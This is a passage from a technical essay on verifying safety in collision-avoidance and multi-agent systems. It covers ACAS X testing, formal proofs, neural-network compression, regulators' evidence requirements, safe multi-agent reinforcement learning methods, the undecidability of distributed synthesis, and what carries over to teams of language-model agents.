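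The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulating the logic and changing it, by hand or with an optimiser, to find an acceptable balance between safety and unnecessary alerts. They treated the penalties in the model as settings to adjust, and used the simulated failure and alert rates to judge whether the settings were good enough. Measuring the disaster probability directly partly avoids the danger of relying on a badly chosen penalty.

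Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce FAA figures comparing TCAS with a development version of ACAS Xa:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, 6 million simulated | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| The same, 75 million simulated | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| The same, 100,000 simulated | 411 | 187 | 54% |
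| Alerts, 293,000 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed advisories, 293,000 encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS Xa was better on both safety and alerts. It reduced risk by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters, so a single percentage would be misleading.

These are rates per encounter, not per flight hour. Suppose that an aircraft has an encounter of the kind in the first row once every 100,000 hours. If one near mid-air collision in ten is an actual collision, the collision rate is

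1/100,000 × 1.74/10,000 × 1/10 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

or about one in six billion hours. Engineers can thus estimate a rate that nobody could measure directly by multiplying several rates that they can measure. The result inherits the errors in each factor. If encounters are ten times as common as assumed, so are collisions, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

### Importance sampling

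Plain simulation wastes most of its runs on encounters in which nothing goes wrong. With importance sampling, engineers make dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correct for the change. Each run that ends in failure counts with a weight:

weight = (probability of the run in the original model) / (probability of the run in the altered model)

The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

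Suppose that a near mid-air collision requires three independent events, such as a late response, a sudden turn and a tracking error, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The failure probability is one in a billion. Engineers can raise the probability of each event to one half, so that one run in eight fails. Each failure then has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. In 1,000 runs, about 125 fail, and the estimate is

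125 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁹

The standard error is about 8% of the estimate. Plain simulation would need roughly 140 billion runs to be as precise.

The estimate can also be precise but wrong. Suppose that another event, with a probability of 1 in 100 million, causes a collision by itself. If the engineers do not know about this event and leave its probability unchanged, 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. They will still get an estimate near one in a billion with a small standard error, although the true probability is 11 times as high.

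The cross-entropy method helps engineers decide which events to make more common in simulations. It runs a batch of simulations, shifts the event probabilities to make runs like those that came closest to failure more likely, and repeats. This can find combinations of events that an engineer would not have guessed, but it can also concentrate on one kind of failure and neglect another.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

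Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way for it to fail. Lee and colleagues treat the search as a planning problem in which the tester controls everything random in the simulator, such as the pilots' intended manoeuvres. The search program receives rewards according to three rules:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the random event it chose. Since this is never positive for ordinary probabilities, unlikely events incur a larger penalty.
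- If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, which guides the search towards closer encounters.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest reward is the most probable failure. For example, a failure that requires one gust with a probability of 1/1,000 scores −6.9 before the bonus. One that requires three ordinary deviations, each with a probability of 1/5, scores −4.8, so the search ranks it higher.

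The ACAS X simulator is too complicated to control variable by variable, so the search described in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The search can therefore test the collision-avoidance software without access to its internal workings.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb began from below the other aircraft. Others involved very fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres or pilots who at first did the opposite of the advice. The search program chose the random events to cause failures, so the 18% is not an estimate of the risk in service.

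They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 25. Some of these revealed a fault in the coordination rule, which works on pairs of aircraft. Suppose the messages require aircraft A to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Each pair's manoeuvres are compatible, but the three instructions cannot all be followed. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In these encounters all three aircraft received such messages, so they followed the same vertical rate and kept closing on one another. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

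A variant called differential stress testing runs two systems side by side and searches for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 near mid-air collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. The 28 came from only 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22, so many of the cases were closely related and the ratio is not a reliable measure of relative safety. The individual cases were more useful. In some, ACAS X failed because it alerted later than TCAS, and alerting later is also one of the ways it avoids unnecessary alerts.

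A failure may still exist even if the search finds none. The ranking of failures also depends on the model. The simulated pilots did not react to the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive before an advisory, so Lee and colleagues considered some of the sudden manoeuvres even less likely in reality than in the simulator.

### Formal verification

A formal proof can cover every case in a region, including those nobody thought to simulate. Checking the ACAS X table directly is impractical because interpolation divides it into 29,212,664 regions and creates at least half a trillion cases (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*). Researchers instead prove that certain combinations of position and speed are safe for a given advisory, then check whether the system gives that advisory only in those conditions.

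A simplified calculation shows how a proof can cover infinitely many flight paths. Suppose that both aircraft are level at the same altitude and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot may take up to five seconds to respond and must then accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. In the slowest permitted response, the aircraft waits the full five seconds, gains 39 feet in the 3.1 seconds it takes to reach the required rate, and gains another 61 feet in under 2.5 seconds. With any permitted response, the aircraft is therefore at least 100 feet higher within 11 seconds of the advisory.

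If the aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by at most 11,000 feet in that time. The advisory is safe if they start at least 11,500 feet apart, which leaves the required 500 feet. Any quicker or steeper response gains height at least as fast, so the same calculation covers it too.

A computer-checked proof extends this reasoning to a whole flight. The ACAS X theorem, as restated in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), is that an encounter that starts in the safe region never ends in a collision, as long as every new advisory is also safe when the system issues it. The proof shows that one cycle of advice and motion preserves safety, so any number of cycles does too.

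In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions in which ACAS X advice is safe under stated assumptions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they also compared their theorem with the advice from a version then under development and found conflicts between the two. A conflict shows that the advice lacks a safety guarantee, but better advice may not have existed, because in some positions no manoeuvre can prevent a near mid-air collision.

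These proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. In the example above, the gap might never reach 100 feet if the intruder also started climbing. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore modelled the encounter as a game between two independent pilots. They identified regions from which they proved that one aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the other does within certain limits. The limits are necessary because a sufficiently agile intruder could always force a collision. The theorem shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, not that ACAS X would choose it.

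According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. The paper describes a method that derives the formula for the safe region automatically. Engineers could also use such a formula in a safety filter that checks advice during flight.

### Replacing the tables with neural networks

*Reluplex* (2017) reports that the table for ACAS Xu needs more than 2 GB of memory, which was too much for the avionics of the time. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

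The networks saved memory but made certification harder. *Reluplex* introduced a solver that can prove a property of a network for every input in a region, for example that it always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. However, proving what the network advises at one moment does not prove that the aircraft stay apart, because that also depends on how they move and what the network advises next.

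Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked complete flights by working backwards from collisions:

1. They divided all the states that count as a near mid-air collision into about 1.27 million cells.
2. For each cell, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. To make this check finite, they rounded the networks' inputs to a grid.
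4. They repeated these steps until no earlier states remained, which would prove the cell unreachable, or until they reached a point where the aircraft were still out of range, which would reveal a path to a collision.

Bak and Tran found a path to a collision within a minute and confirmed it with the original networks, without rounding. The conditions were ideal, with perfect sensors, immediate responses and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's way when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their result does not show whether the compression caused the failures or the original table would have failed too.

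The same method can also prove safety. Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe for those speeds. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision when the aircraft used the original networks.

They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch found about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and gradually converged, the average was only 0.07 per batch, so about 93% of batches would show no failure. By the rule of three, a batch with no failures puts an upper limit of two in a million on the failure probability. The actual rate, about one in 21 million, was below that limit, but a batch with no failures does not mean the system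 has none.

### Flight tests and deployment

Flight tests cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests. Even with no failures, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.1% on the failure probability. The tests were mainly used to check the simulator and find problems it had missed. Ordinary airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months, which revealed that the early traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes.

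Regulators began approving ACAS X before manufacturers were ready to sell it. RTCA, the US body that develops aviation standards, accepted it in September 2018. The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS equipment under the old standard. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, reported in September 2023 that nobody had applied for certification of ACAS Xa.

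Europe still required TCAS at that time and did not allow ACAS Xa, although EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) proposed admitting it.

In the United States, ACAS X is allowed but not mandatory. Interest in it grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. TCAS worked as intended in that accident, according to Katz and colleagues. The Air Current reports that an analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board found ACAS X would have given the helicopter's pilots a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. The board has recommended ACAS X for every aircraft that now has TCAS, and for helicopters in the busiest controlled airspace. A year after the collision, FlightGlobal reported that a bill pressing the FAA to plan for widespread adoption had not become law.

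Unmanned Airspace reports that two new FAA standards for unmanned aircraft took effect in February 2026. Both cover detection equipment, and one is for radar that can support ACAS Xu.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators assess the collision-avoidance logic and the equipment that runs it separately. For the logic, the main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine in ten near mid-air collisions. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers weigh this ratio against the number of unnecessary alerts. They then publish the agreed logic as a standard, which for ACAS X includes computer code, so manufacturers do not have to design their own logic.

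Regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of equipment failure, depending on its severity. Maggard explains that the FAA classes a missing or incorrect advisory as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, and a false advisory as "major", one level below hazardous. Aviation guidance normally limits hazardous failures to about one per ten million flight hours. The FAA allows a higher probability here because pilots can also look out for other aircraft and air traffic controllers help keep aircraft apart.

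Demonstrating even the normal limit by testing alone would take 30 million failure-free hours. The FAA therefore also requires developers to follow a strict process for specifying, reviewing and testing any software that could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew. Once in service, the system broadcasts a report each time it issues an advisory, and regulators use these reports to look for problems that earlier tests missed.

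These requirements limit how often the system may fail and how often it may disturb pilots. They do not require a manufacturer to prove that the policy is optimal or to bound its optimality gap.

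## Can safety be enforced without an optimal policy?

Engineers can enforce safety without an optimal policy if they can state the hazard precisely, predict how the agents will move, and make sure a safe action is always available. A separate rule then limits what the agents may do, and the safety guarantee holds for any policy. These conditions are harder to meet for a team than for a single agent, and several recent methods with safety theorems still produce safety violations in simulation.

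### Limiting the average cost during training

One common approach builds safety into training. Each agent i receives a cost Cᵢ for unsafe events, separate from the team's reward. Training then looks for the joint policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

E[ Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aᵢ,ₜ) ] ≤ cᵢ

for every agent, where γ is the discount factor and cᵢ is a limit that the designer chooses. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, use this formulation and point out that agents affect one another's costs indirectly. A car that runs a red light may not endanger anyone at that moment, but it disrupts the traffic and can create hazards later.

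An earlier method, MACPO, updates the agents in turn and keeps each change small. In theory, every round of training improves the reward and keeps the average costs within their limits. Zhao and colleagues say, however, that MACPO's approximations often make an update infeasible, so it needs extra steps to recover. Their method is simpler, but it has only an approximate bound on how far the average cost can exceed its limit. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) extends the approach to agents with several limits each. The updates can also produce a policy that breaks a limit, so the method includes a recovery step that concentrates on the limits exceeded by the most.

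Like any limit on an average, this one permits individual violations, and discounting makes the problem worse. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1, γ is 0.99 and the limit is 0.01. A policy that always causes a collision at step 500, and no others, has an expected cost of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so it satisfies the limit. A limit on the conditional value at risk could also allow rare collisions.

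A limit of zero closes this loophole, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But it also tends to make training unstable. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the cost can never be below a limit of zero, so λ can only rise. As it rises, each remaining violation changes the policy more.

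### Large populations of similar agents

For some problems, an average is the right thing to limit. *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2024) gives the example of a planner who divides a repair budget among many damaged structures after a disaster and treats each structure as an agent. The planner cares about total spending, not about what any one structure receives.

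With many identical agents, the planner can pretend that the population is infinite. Random differences between agents then average out, and the planner needs to track only the share of agents in each state, called the mean field. If each agent has |X| states and |U| actions and there are N agents, the error from this simplification is proportional to

e = (√|X| + √|U|)/√N

With 100 states, 100 actions and 10,000 agents, e is (10 + 10)/100 = 0.2, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem. Four times as many agents would halve e, so adding agents makes this approximation more accurate, even though it makes exact planning harder. If the rewards, costs and movements do not depend on how many agents choose each action, the √|U| term disappears and e falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

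A policy that just meets the limit in an infinite population could exceed it in a finite one. Mondal and colleagues therefore solve the infinite-population problem with a slightly stricter limit. They prove that the resulting policy meets the original limit when N agents use it, and that its reward falls short of the optimum by at most a constant multiple of e.

The proof needs several assumptions:

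- The agents are identical, and each knows how the whole population is distributed over the states.
- Small changes in that distribution cause only small changes in rewards, costs, movements and policies. With γ = 0.99, a combined measure of this sensitivity must stay below about 0.01.
- Some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The less room there is, the larger the possible loss of reward.
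- The population is large enough.

Learning the policy can also take a lot of data. The number of samples grows as 1/e⁶, where e is the error, so halving the error takes 64 times as many samples.

The theorem limits a discounted cost averaged over all the agents. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.001 per agent, a population of 10,000 robots could have ten crashes per run on average, or more if they happen late, when discounting reduces their cost. The result therefore suits budgets and energy use better than collisions.

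### Which states are safe?

To prevent individual violations, engineers have to restrict every state the team enters, not just forbid the violation itself. A team can reach a state where nothing has gone wrong yet but a violation is already unavoidable.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other in a corridor at 3 metres per second and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop. They must therefore start braking when they are at least 2 × 2.25 + 1 = 5.5 metres apart. If they are 4 metres apart and still moving at full speed, they have not yet broken the rule, but they can no longer avoid breaking it.

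The states to protect therefore form a smaller set, called a controlled invariant set. From every state in it, some joint action keeps the team inside. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) finds such sets by computing the smallest safety margin the team would reach under a given policy and changing the policy to increase it. The method updates one agent at a time, so for ten agents with five actions each, it compares 50 actions in each state instead of 5^10 (about 9.8 million) joint actions.

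As in ordinary planning, the search can stop at a local optimum and miss states in which the agents could stay safe only by changing their policies together. The team would then avoid some states unnecessarily.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the safe set into a condition on each action. Let b(s) be a function that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose that the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a when the agent takes action a. The action must then satisfy

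∇b(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) + α(b(s)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which b changes. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. For b to be a barrier function, every safe state must have an available action that satisfies the inequality.

At the edge of the safe set, b and α(b) are both zero, so b cannot decrease and the system cannot leave. Farther inside, b may decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues) restates the standard theorem that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if its controller always satisfies the inequality and varies smoothly enough.

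As an example, take two slow robots that can change speed instantly. They are d metres apart and must keep at least 1 metre between them, so b = d − 1. With α(b) = 0.5b, the inequality limits their closing speed to 0.5(d − 1):

| Distance apart | Highest closing speed | Each robot's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

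A safety filter applies this limit to an existing policy. At each moment, it chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. If both robots' policies propose 1 metre per second, the filter changes nothing until the robots are 5 metres apart, and then slows them gradually. Six seconds later they are 1.2 metres apart and have almost stopped. The result would be just as safe if the policies were random, because the filter checks each action regardless of how it was chosen.

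For robots that need time to brake, b must also subtract their stopping distances. If each brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a suitable function is b = d − 1 − v₁²/4 − v₂²/4, where v₁ and v₂ are their speeds towards each other.

### Shields

A shield does the same job when the system has a finite number of states and actions. A program computes it from a model before the agents start:

1. It begins with every state in which no disaster has happened.
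2. It removes each state where no joint action is certain to lead to another state on the list.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes.

The shield then blocks any action that could take the team off the list. Because the shield exists before training begins, it can protect the agents while they learn and afterwards.

A team needs either one central shield that observes the whole system or a separate shield for each agent. Suppose two robots are on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and each can enter or wait. A central shield blocks only the case where both enter, which leaves three of the four joint actions. Separate shields cannot communicate, so each needs its own list of permitted actions, and every combination must be safe. This means one robot must always wait, which leaves two joint actions. If that robot cannot detect whether the doorway is clear, it may have to wait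 forever.

Poor sensors can make a shield useless even when the model is perfect. In DecTiger, an agent can never be certain where the tiger is, however many noises it hears. A shield that requires certainty would therefore never let an agent open a door. At horizon 3, the team would score −6 instead of the optimal 5.19.

### Learning a safe policy with Def-MARL

Designing barriers and shields by hand takes expertise, so researchers have tried to learn safe behaviour directly. Def-MARL, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed to avoid the unstable multiplier λ, requires every agent to stay safe at every step. Let J be the task cost of a policy and h its worst violation, where h is positive if the policy is ever unsafe. For a given cost budget z, training looks for the policy that minimises

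max{ h, J − z }

The agents then use the smallest budget for which this number is zero or less. Suppose one policy has a task cost of 4 but is unsafe, with h = 0.2, and another has a task cost of 6 and is safe, with h = −0.1. With a budget of 5, the two policies score 0.2 and 1, so neither is acceptable. The smallest acceptable budget is 6, where the second policy scores 0. Because the budget is added to the task cost and not multiplied by it, a large budget does not destabilise training the way a large λ does.

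Training uses information from all the agents, but each agent can choose its budget from its own observations and messages. In theory, connected agents should share their budgets and use the largest. The experiments left this step out, and a separate comparison found that doing so made little difference.

In six simulated tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of the agents stayed safe for the whole run. On one task, a policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a group of 512, so two or three agents per run still broke a safety rule. In tests with real quadcopters, three drones passed through a narrow corridor in all 16 runs without breaking a safety rule, and two drones inspected a moving target safely in all 16. By the calculation used for failure-free tests, 16 safe runs are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 17%.

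Def-MARL also illustrates how much caution reduces performance. Its safety margin makes the agents act as if they were closer to a violation than the network predicts, to allow for errors in that prediction. Zhang and colleagues varied the margin in a task where three agents form a line:

| Safety margin | Agents that stayed safe | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
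| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

Increasing the margin from zero to its largest value eliminated the observed violations and raised the average task cost by about 25%, though costs varied considerably between runs.

### Learning the barrier with DGPPO

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, which learns a barrier function and a policy together without knowing the equations of motion. The method starts from a theorem about fixed policies. For any policy, the worst violation that would occur if the agents followed it from a given state, taken as a function of that state, is a valid barrier function. With the policy "brake until stopped", for instance, this function measures how close the robots would come if they braked now. Wherever braking would keep them safe, a suitable action exists,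 because they can brake.

The method works in discrete time steps. With b positive in safe states, as before, and a constant k between 0 and 1, its condition is

b(next state) ≥ (1 − k) × b(current state)

DGPPO penalises the policy during training for breaking this condition. The penalty counts only how far an action falls short, so a margin in one state cannot offset a violation in another. If half the states miss the condition by 1 and the other half satisfy it with 1 to spare, the ordinary average is zero, but DGPPO's measure is 0.5.

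In seven simulated tasks with three agents, DGPPO had a safety rate close to 100% and the lowest task cost of the methods with similar safety. It also did well with five and seven agents. Replacing the learned barrier with the raw safety requirement in one task reduced safety by about 15%. This is the same problem as in the example of the robots 4 metres apart, because a function that shows only whether a rule is broken now does not show when it has become too late to brake.

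### What is proved and what is observed?

Ahmad and colleagues use a high-level policy to choose skills, such as cruising at constant speed, and a low-level controller to carry them out within barrier constraints. They tested this method on five simulated road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles, where success meant arriving without crashing or leaving the road. They summarise the success rate as at least 95%, but their detailed results range from 93% to 99%, depending on the layout and the version of the method. Other learning methods reached at most 85%. With a low-level controller that had no barriers, success fell to 14% at an intersection and to zero on the other four layouts.

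The accompanying theorem guarantees safety as long as the vehicles satisfy the barrier constraints. The simulation did not fully match the theorem's assumptions, because the barriers use a simple model of a vehicle's motion while the simulator uses a physics engine. Some failures may also have been delays rather than crashes. With the lanes narrowed from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%, partly because vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time.

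*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended abstract from AAMAS 2026, has a wider gap between claim and result. It states that its method consistently achieves zero violations, but its table shows a violation rate of 3.3%. The rate was 31% for a method without constraints and 2.3% for MACPO, which reached fewer of its goals. The abstract defines the violation rate as one minus the arrival rate, which would make the proposed method's rate 17%, so it is unclear what the 3.3% measures.

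During training, a neural network learns to imitate a solver that enforces the barrier condition, and it receives a penalty for breaking the condition. In use, the network adds its correction to the policy's action and nothing checks the result, so violations can occur.

| Method | What the guarantee requires | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | The exact best policy and exact predictions of violations | 97.9–99.0% of agents stayed safe with three agents |
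| DGPPO | The barrier condition holds in every state | Close to 100% of agents stayed safe |
| HMARL-CBF | The vehicles satisfy every barrier constraint | 93–99% of vehicles arrived |
| Deng and colleagues | The trained network satisfies the barrier condition | 3.3% violation rate |

The rates measure different things in different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. None of the rates is near the level that aviation regulators expect. The Def-MARL and DGPPO papers acknowledge that their guarantees may not hold when training is imperfect.

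### How filters fail

A barrier that the agents enforce at run time is more reliable than one they only learned to respect, but it can still fail.

The filter's model may be wrong. Suppose the two robots at 3 metres per second start braking 5.5 metres apart, as their filter calculates, but the floor is wet and they can brake only half as hard as the model assumes. When they are 1 metre apart, each is still moving at about 2.1 metres per second, even though the filter's inequality held in the model up to the start of braking. Sensor errors have the same effect, because the filter checks the measured state and not the real one.

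A robot may also have no safe action left. For example, it may need to back away from one neighbour when another is behind it, so that it can satisfy either constraint alone but not both. Ground robots can often avoid this by stopping, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air.

Separate filters can fail together even if each works as designed. Suppose two robots are 3 metres apart and the minimum is 1 metre, which leaves 2 metres to spare. Under DGPPO's discrete-time condition with k = 0.6, each robot may use up to 60% of the spare distance in one step. If each filter treats the other robot as stationary, both robots can advance 1.2 metres. They would then be 0.6 metres apart, below the minimum, although each filter calculated 1.8. The filters need a shared rule for dividing the available distance, which a team with agents from different manufacturers may not have.

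Filters can also block each other. The two slow robots in the corridor stop just over a metre apart and stay there, because one would have to back up before they could pass. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter minimises the change to the current action without accounting for later effects, which can cause such deadlocks. Under the ACAS X coordination rule, contradictory messages kept three aircraft on the same vertical path, a more dangerous version of the problem.

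Adding a filter also changes the policy. If a planner has proved that a joint policy is within one point of the optimum, the proof no longer applies once a filter overrides some of the policy's actions. The other agents may also misread the overridden actions, because their own policies assume the original policy. Training the agents with the filter in place reduces this problem, but the resulting policy then needs its own upper bound.

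### Can a program find a guaranteed controller?

Instead of designing a filter by hand, engineers could use a program to find controllers that are certain to be safe. For a team with separate observations, this is as hard as exact planning, even if the program ignores the reward. In the tiling quiz, if losing a point counts as a disaster, the agents have a joint policy that never causes a disaster exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether a perfectly safe joint policy exists is therefore NEXP-hard.

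Distributed synthesis means automatically constructing a controller for each component of a system from a specification of correct behaviour. In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that this problem is undecidable for systems that run forever, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether suitable controllers exist, even for two components that each receive their own inputs.

The proof resembles the tiling quiz. Each component must output successive snapshots of a computer's memory on request, without knowing which snapshot the other is producing. The specification compares their outputs whenever they are on the same snapshot or one step apart. The components can pass every check only by reproducing the computer's real calculation. If the specification also requires the calculation to finish, suitable controllers exist exactly when the calculation finishes, and no algorithm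 can determine for every calculation whether it finishes.

Sven Schewe showed in 2014 that distributed synthesis remains undecidable even for very simple safety specifications, which require only that something bad never happens.

Restricting how information is divided among the components helps more. Pnueli and Rosner found that the problem is decidable for a pipeline, in which each component passes information to the next. In 2005, Bernd Finkbeiner and Schewe identified the general condition for decidability, which is that no two components may each receive information from the environment that the other lacks. This condition resembles the chain of command that makes Dec-POMDPs easier to solve. Even when it holds, the running time can grow extremely fast with the number of components.

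A limit on each controller's memory also makes the problem decidable, because a program can try every controller up to that size. If none of them works, a larger one still might.

Hand-designed filters avoid these results because they do not have to find a safe controller whenever one exists. They use a simple condition that is sufficient for safety but rules out some safe behaviour.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

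For the two robots in the corridor, a few assumptions are enough for a complete proof. Each robot moves at no more than 3 metres per second, starts braking within half a second of reaching the trigger distance, and decelerates by at least 1 metre per second squared, even on a wet floor. It measures the distance to the other robot to within 0.2 metres. Both robots run the same rule.

Each robot then travels at most 1.5 metres before braking and 4.5 metres while braking. The trigger distance is therefore

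2 × (1.5 + 4.5) + 1 + 0.2 = 13.2 metres

If both robots start more than 13.2 metres apart and brake when their measured distance falls to 13.2 metres, they stop at least 1 metre apart. The proof holds whatever policy was driving the robots before they braked, and they need not exchange messages. It requires limits on the model's error instead of an exact model. Ahmad and colleagues similarly suggest robust barrier functions for vehicles whose motion is uncertain.

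The extra margin reduces performance. With instant reactions, perfect sensors and a dry floor, the robots could have waited until they were 5.5 metres apart. A corridor may hold fewer than half as many robots under realistic assumptions as under ideal ones.

The rule works because a robot can always stop, and stopping is safe whatever a correctly working neighbour does. If one robot's brakes or software fail, the other can stop in time and still be hit. The robots need a separate priority rule to get past each other, such as one that makes the robot with the higher serial number back up. The proof covers only the hazard that the engineers described, so it does not rule out two stationary robots blocking an emergency exit.

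## What carries over to teams of language-model agents?

The hardness results apply to teams of language-model agents, but the methods for bounding the optimality gap mostly do not. An agent here is a large language model that can use tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, and several agents can divide a job between them. On open-ended work, nobody can compute how far such a team is from optimal. Developers instead judge it by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks.

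### A conversation as a Dec-POMDP

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), since updated to cover language models, describes how researchers fit these teams into the standard model:

| Part of the Dec-POMDP | In a language-model team |
|---|---|
| Local observation | The prompt an agent receives |
| Local action | The complete response it generates |
| Horizon | The limit on the number of turns |
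| Reward | One joint score for the whole team |

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds a fixed vocabulary, a maximum response length and a context window (the amount of text an agent can read at once). Messages to other agents are part of the action. These limits make the problem finite but still large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, an agent has 10^500 possible actions at each turn, compared with three in DecTiger.

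The hardness results apply to teams of language-model agents because they are theorems about the problems and hold for any kind of agent. If a language model runs without random sampling and its number of steps grows polynomially with the length of the problem, it is a polynomial-time algorithm. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an optimal or ε-optimal joint policy for every Dec-POMDP. A better model may still solve more of the problems people actually give it.

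Language-model agents can explain themselves to one another in ordinary language, but the team would amount to a single decision-maker only if every agent received everything the others had read, instantly and without penalty. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agents have to compress what they know into messages, which loses information. In their experiments, teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Goldman and Zilberstein's result for messages that carry a penalty therefore applies, and the worst case is as hard as it is without communication.

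### Why the bounds do not carry over

The solvers that bound the optimality gap take as input the probabilities T and O, the reward function R and a list of actions. For a team that edits a large program or searches the web, there are too many actions to list, and nobody can write down the probability of every possible result of every command.

The reward also depends partly on the designers' choices. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, train a team with a joint reward that combines quality, speed and coordination overhead. Giving more weight to speed could make a different joint policy optimal, and no theorem determines the right weights.

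A benchmark gives a crude upper bound on how far a team is from optimal, because no team can score more than 100%. Qiu and colleagues' team of agents passed 74.6% of the tests in a coding benchmark, so its pass rate is at most 25.4 percentage points below the best possible. The true gap is smaller if some of the tests are impossible to pass. The bound applies only to those tasks and that scoring method, so the team could be near-optimal on the benchmark but far from optimal in a real workplace.

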